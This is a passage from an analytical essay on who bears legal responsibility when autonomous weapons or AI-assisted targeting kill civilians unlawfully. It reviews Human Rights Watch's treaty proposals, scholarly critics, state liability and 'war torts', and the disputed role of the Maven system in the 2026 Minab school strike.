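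A ban would close the gap only where states obeyed it. If a government used a prohibited weapon, its responsibility would be clearer, because the use would breach the treaty. But an operator who had not meant to attack civilians would still not be guilty of attacking them, and could be convicted of using the weapon only if states had made that a crime.

### Human Rights Watch's position in 2025 and 2026

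Human Rights Watch no longer asks only for a ban. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also published with the Harvard clinic, calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The treaty would ban weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, which are roughly the ones Human Rights Watch wanted to ban in 2015, and also any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty could require that operators understand how they work, that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that forces limit where, for how long and against what they use them.

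Bhuta could accept much of the regulatory half of this treaty, so the disagreement is now mainly about the prohibitions. Human Rights Watch still cites the accountability gap, as one of six human rights concerns. It now adds that the opacity of AI makes it harder to hold operators criminally liable for a machine they cannot understand. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the governments that raised the gap at the UN in May 2025.

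Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) extends the claim to AI that helps people choose targets, and leaves autonomous weapons aside. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It attributes the accountability gap to the systems' opaque design, which military secrecy and licensing make harder to scrutinise, and identifies the role of private companies as a further challenge. Since people still approve the attacks, this gap resembles Bhuta's diffuse responsibility more closely than the missing criminal intent in the 2015 argument.

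In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the UN expert group's final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although the text did not reflect all the progress states had made. Days before the November review conference, the organization's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The conference's agreement fell short of the mandate for a new law that Human Rights Watch had wanted.

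## The critics who deny the gap or its importance

Critics of the accountability argument make four claims that people often confuse, though someone can accept any one of them and reject the others. Some lawyers say that a person is always at fault when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Others accept that sometimes nobody is at fault, but say that soldiers' mistakes leave the same gap, or that the state is responsible anyway. McDougall thinks that a gap may well exist but cannot settle whether governments should ban the weapons.

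### Someone is always at fault

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, wrote an early reply to Human Rights Watch, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argued that people can be responsible for what a weapon does without controlling the particular attack, because someone has to program it and someone has to decide where to use it. In his view, an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into an area where the two mix, and so does a commander who orders this. He called the idea of robots taking on a life of their own "an invention of Hollywood" and compared a weapon that strays from its instructions to a missile that loses guidance.

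Charles Dunlap and Tim McFarland, whom McDougall quotes, argue that the fault lies in launching the weapon. Dunlap says that deploying a weapon one expects to attack in unforeseeable ways is already a punishable breach. McFarland argues that if the attackers could take enough precautions to ensure that the weapon struck only lawful targets, they controlled it and can be held responsible for the result, and that if they could not, launching it violated the principle of distinction. The book chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) applies similar reasoning to institutions and blames any gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice".

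McDougall replies that a state may lawfully deploy a weapon that sometimes errs, provided that it errs in the kinds of case where people also struggle, such as judging whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Such a weapon could still produce the test case, in which the operator lacks criminal intent. McDougall doubts that even a national law against recklessness would apply to this operator, since a reasonable person might have launched the weapon too. Schmitt later moved somewhat closer to her position. In a blog post that she quotes, he reported asking an expert whether a weapon might learn that killing everyone is more efficient than attacking only lawful targets. The expert could not absolutely rule it out for the future.

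McDougall is more convincing than McFarland here, because McFarland's dilemma depends on what counts as enough precautions. If attackers had to exclude every possible error, artillery would be unlawful too. Humanitarian law requires them to do everything feasible, and they can do that and still kill the wrong people. McFarland also assumes too readily that if a launch is unlawful, someone is guilty of a crime, since the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate offence.

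Bhuta shares these critics' interest in decisions made before an attack, but not their confidence in the existing rules. He told Fleming that AI systems can make mistakes because they cannot deal with "all eventualities on the battlefield". This is closer to McDougall's view than to Schmitt's in 2013. Bhuta also described the humanitarian rules that already apply to autonomous weapons, but still called for regulation.

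Schmitt's account of the Article 36 review gives some support to Bhuta's call. Reviewers assess whether a weapon is lawful in itself, and generally do not consider whether a particular use would be proportionate. According to Schmitt, even a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians at all may be lawful in itself, because an army could use it against tanks in a remote desert. An officer who knows only that a weapon passed its review therefore knows very little about whether to use it in a town.

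### Soldiers' honest mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor in Copenhagen who also advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, concedes that unpredictable weapons will cause some killings for which nobody is criminally responsible, but objects in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that human soldiers create the same gap. A drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, genuinely believing them to be Taliban fighters, commits no war crime. Neither does a soldier who shoots a child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. An honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness, even if it was grossly negligent. Command responsibility does not apply either, because no soldier has committed a crime.

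Heller argues that the gap is a reason to oppose autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than soldiers do. He expects the weapons eventually to comply with humanitarian law better than people, who fight while tired, frightened and biased.

Heller also thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of finding a culprit among many people. A criminal order would probably leave a trace in the machine, and the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew enough to be guilty. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did, and Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

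That conviction would be hard to obtain even with proof that the programmer knew about the flaw, because the officer committed no crime to which the programmer could be an accessory. McDougall also cites McFarland and Tim McCormack, who identify another obstacle: a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and programmers usually finish their work before the conflict starts.

Heller's comparison of error rates also leaves out how much armies would use the weapons. Suppose soldiers make a fatal honest mistake in two of every 1,000 attacks and autonomous weapons in only one. If the weapons are so cheap and fast that the army launches 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the number of these mistakes rises from two to five. Heller might answer that this is an objection to more war, whatever the weapon. He does think the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is the risk that they will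 make it easier for democracies to go to war.

Marta Bo, who co-wrote the 2022 study with Bruun and Boulanin, answered Heller in the same journal with *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Bo agrees that the law already leaves many mistakes unpunished, but denies that anyone can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors, because armed forces mostly plan to combine people and machines. For example, engineers might train a system on too few images of civilians, and a hurried operator might then approve a wrong target that the system proposes. Bo cites the concept of a "forced error", a human error that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. There are also no good statistics on how often people choose wrong targets, so there is no benchmark for machines.

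Bo also denies that the law must tolerate the existing gap. She thinks armed forces too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in the whole process of choosing targets. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of a strike after which everyone feels blameless. The officer who estimated casualties felt pressure from the commander, the commander trusted the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence. Bo expects criminal law to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to foreseeable risks. But she warns against simply blaming the nearest person, as happened to pilots after accidents in which automated systems had much of the control.

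Bo shows that nobody can yet say whether autonomous weapons would leave a smaller accountability gap than soldiers do. She does not refute Heller's principle that these weapons should be compared with real soldiers rather than with perfect accountability. Her main examples are systems such as Lavender, where people approved the targets. A court applying a rule based on foreseeable risk would still acquit everyone in the test case.

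In May 2025 Bo warned that accountability might become "so diffused and obscured" that it effectively disappeared, and five months later Bhuta described the same danger in similar words. His comment that complex technologies commonly cause this problem fits Heller's claim that autonomous weapons are not a special case. But Bhuta did not compare weapons with soldiers in the interview, so it does not show whether he would accept a gap no larger than the present one.

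### The state is responsible anyway

Most of this debate concerns individual responsibility, but Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that autonomous weapons raise no unique problem for state responsibility, which generally does not require intent. She imagines a military base abroad with a defensive weapon that detects approaching threats. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore its warnings. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile and the commander authorizes fire, while in the other, a fully autonomous weapon fires without that check.

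Pacholska holds the state responsible in the version without a check, because the commander had not done everything feasible to verify the target and the decision to use the weapon counts as the state's own conduct. The version with sentries is harder because, if no further precaution was feasible, the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake. She thinks one can defend the view that such a mistake breaches no law. On that view, neither the commander nor the state acted unlawfully, even though the villagers were killed. Pacholska thinks this is the real gap and that it lies in humanitarian law, regardless of whether the wrong information came from software or sentries.

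Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches the principle of distinction. Some argue that it does, because Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on civilians without mentioning the attacker's state of mind, although it requires wilfulness for the corresponding crime. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to treat damage from Eritrean shelling as unlawful when the evidence suggested neither an intention to target civilians nor other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Compensation payments do not settle the question, because governments often pay without admitting responsibility, even for obvious violations.

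This uncertainty matters for the test case. Pacholska's argument against the state is strongest when the commander could have made a further check and did not. If the state had tested the weapon thoroughly and no further check was feasible, it would be much more like the state whose sentries were honestly mistaken. She also notes that lawyers usually excuse a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, while an overlooked design flaw may make the state responsible under Article 36. It is unclear whether harmful behaviour that the weapon learned for itself would be more like a malfunction or a design flaw.

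Pacholska suggests treating weapons that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state. Their conduct would then count directly as the state's, and a commander who had used a properly reviewed weapon would not have to face charges. States already have special liability for some objects, such as those they launch into space, but no general rule makes them liable for everything they own. If a breach of distinction requires intent, however, attributing the weapon's conduct to the state would not settle whether there was a breach, because a machine has no intentions.

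### Proof, courts and "war torts"

Even a clear breach by a state can be hard to prove. Victims do not have to identify a guilty officer, which removes much of the difficulty Bhuta described. But they may have to show which precautions were feasible, and the attacking state holds the sensor data, test reports and orders.

They also need a court that can hear the claim, and few can, because of state immunity and the need for both governments' consent. The commission that judged Eritrea and Ethiopia existed only because the two governments agreed to create it after their war, and Pacholska describes its power to rule on such violations as exceedingly rare. Boutin observes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that scholars have done relatively little to work out how state responsibility would apply.

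Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants to strengthen state liability through "war torts", named after the civil wrongs for which people can sue under national law. In 2016 she proposed making states liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons even if no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Bo quotes her view that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap".

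Crootof's broader proposal would cover both Pacholska's villagers and the victims in the test case, because nobody would have to prove a breach. It would also give governments a financial reason to choose safer weapons. But states would have to accept the liability and create a body to hear the claims, and governments that resist rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to volunteer to pay for lawful attacks. Human Rights Watch could also still complain that compensation without fault assigns no blame.

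War torts would complement the due diligence that Bhuta's fellow commissioners recommend, because a state would pay even when reasonable care had failed to prevent harm. Bhuta did not mention compensation or state liability in his interview with Fleming. But he said that some countries are unwilling to "take accountability for actions in war", so he would probably think a legal duty to pay is not enough without a way to enforce it.

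### Whether a gap could justify a ban

McDougall accepts that the test case may leave a gap in criminal responsibility, but thinks campaigners reverse the usual order when they argue for banning a weapon because nobody could be convicted for its effects. States usually prohibit conduct first and make it a crime afterwards. She represented Australia in the negotiations that added crimes involving biological weapons, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers to the Rome Statute in 2017. For most states there, a key question was whether international law already clearly prohibited the weapon. McDougall adds that the campaigners' reasoning would also require a ban on human soldiers, who can kill civilians unlawfully without being guilty of a crime.

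She also argues that states can close any gap by amending criminal law. Governments mainly have to decide whether to tolerate the risk that a carefully tested weapon will kill civilians unlawfully and, if not, whom to hold responsible when it does.

The power to amend the law is a weaker answer than it seems, because only strict liability would cover the test case. McDougall acknowledges the objection that lowering the standard of fault would make a scapegoat of someone who was not truly culpable. If the only choices are an unfair conviction and no conviction, supporters of a ban can reasonably count that against the weapons. McDougall is right that the gap alone cannot settle the question, but it can still be one reason among several for a ban.

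Bhuta can object to a ban on practical grounds without denying the gap. He disagrees with McDougall about how well accountability can guide policy. She thinks it offers no meaningful guidance on whether to prohibit or restrict the weapons. He told Fleming that effective legal frameworks "require ways of attributing responsibility for violations", so for him accountability helps determine what good regulation must contain.

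### A gap in the rules or a difficulty of proof

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "gap" both for missing evidence about who was responsible and for rules that would hold nobody responsible even if all the facts were known. For individuals, the test case is a gap in the rules, and the honest mistake Pacholska describes may be one for states as well.

The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* mostly describes difficulties in applying the law. It says the existing rules are valid, but that opaque software makes it hard to trace who programmed, activated or authorized an attack. Bhuta's 2025 remarks, read literally, are also about a difficulty in applying the law.

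The two problems need different remedies. Better records can help investigators find a culprit, but where there is none, the victims would need a new form of liability such as Crootof's. Even with better records, a family might know exactly which state broke which rule and still have no court in which to sue.

### The Minab school strike

The difference matters for a recent attack in which the role of AI is disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that Maven, a system that helps US forces choose targets, recommended the site. Maven supports human decisions, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. David Petraeus, a retired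 US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Other reports point to ordinary failures. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike Iranian girls school* cites a New York Times report that US officers had prepared the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. The review attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI, though Erfan's headline mentions only AI.

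The UN mission reached a conclusion about the state without American cooperation. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target, as Lotz (2026) reported in September in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The mission classified the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking a nearby military site, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. But someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

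Establishing which individuals were responsible has been much harder. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Pentagon may therefore know who made the crucial decisions while the victims' families do not. Even full disclosure might not lead to a conviction, because an officer who honestly relied on old intelligence could plead a mistake of fact. The finding that the United States failed to verify the target does not depend on that officer's state of mind or on what Maven contributed.
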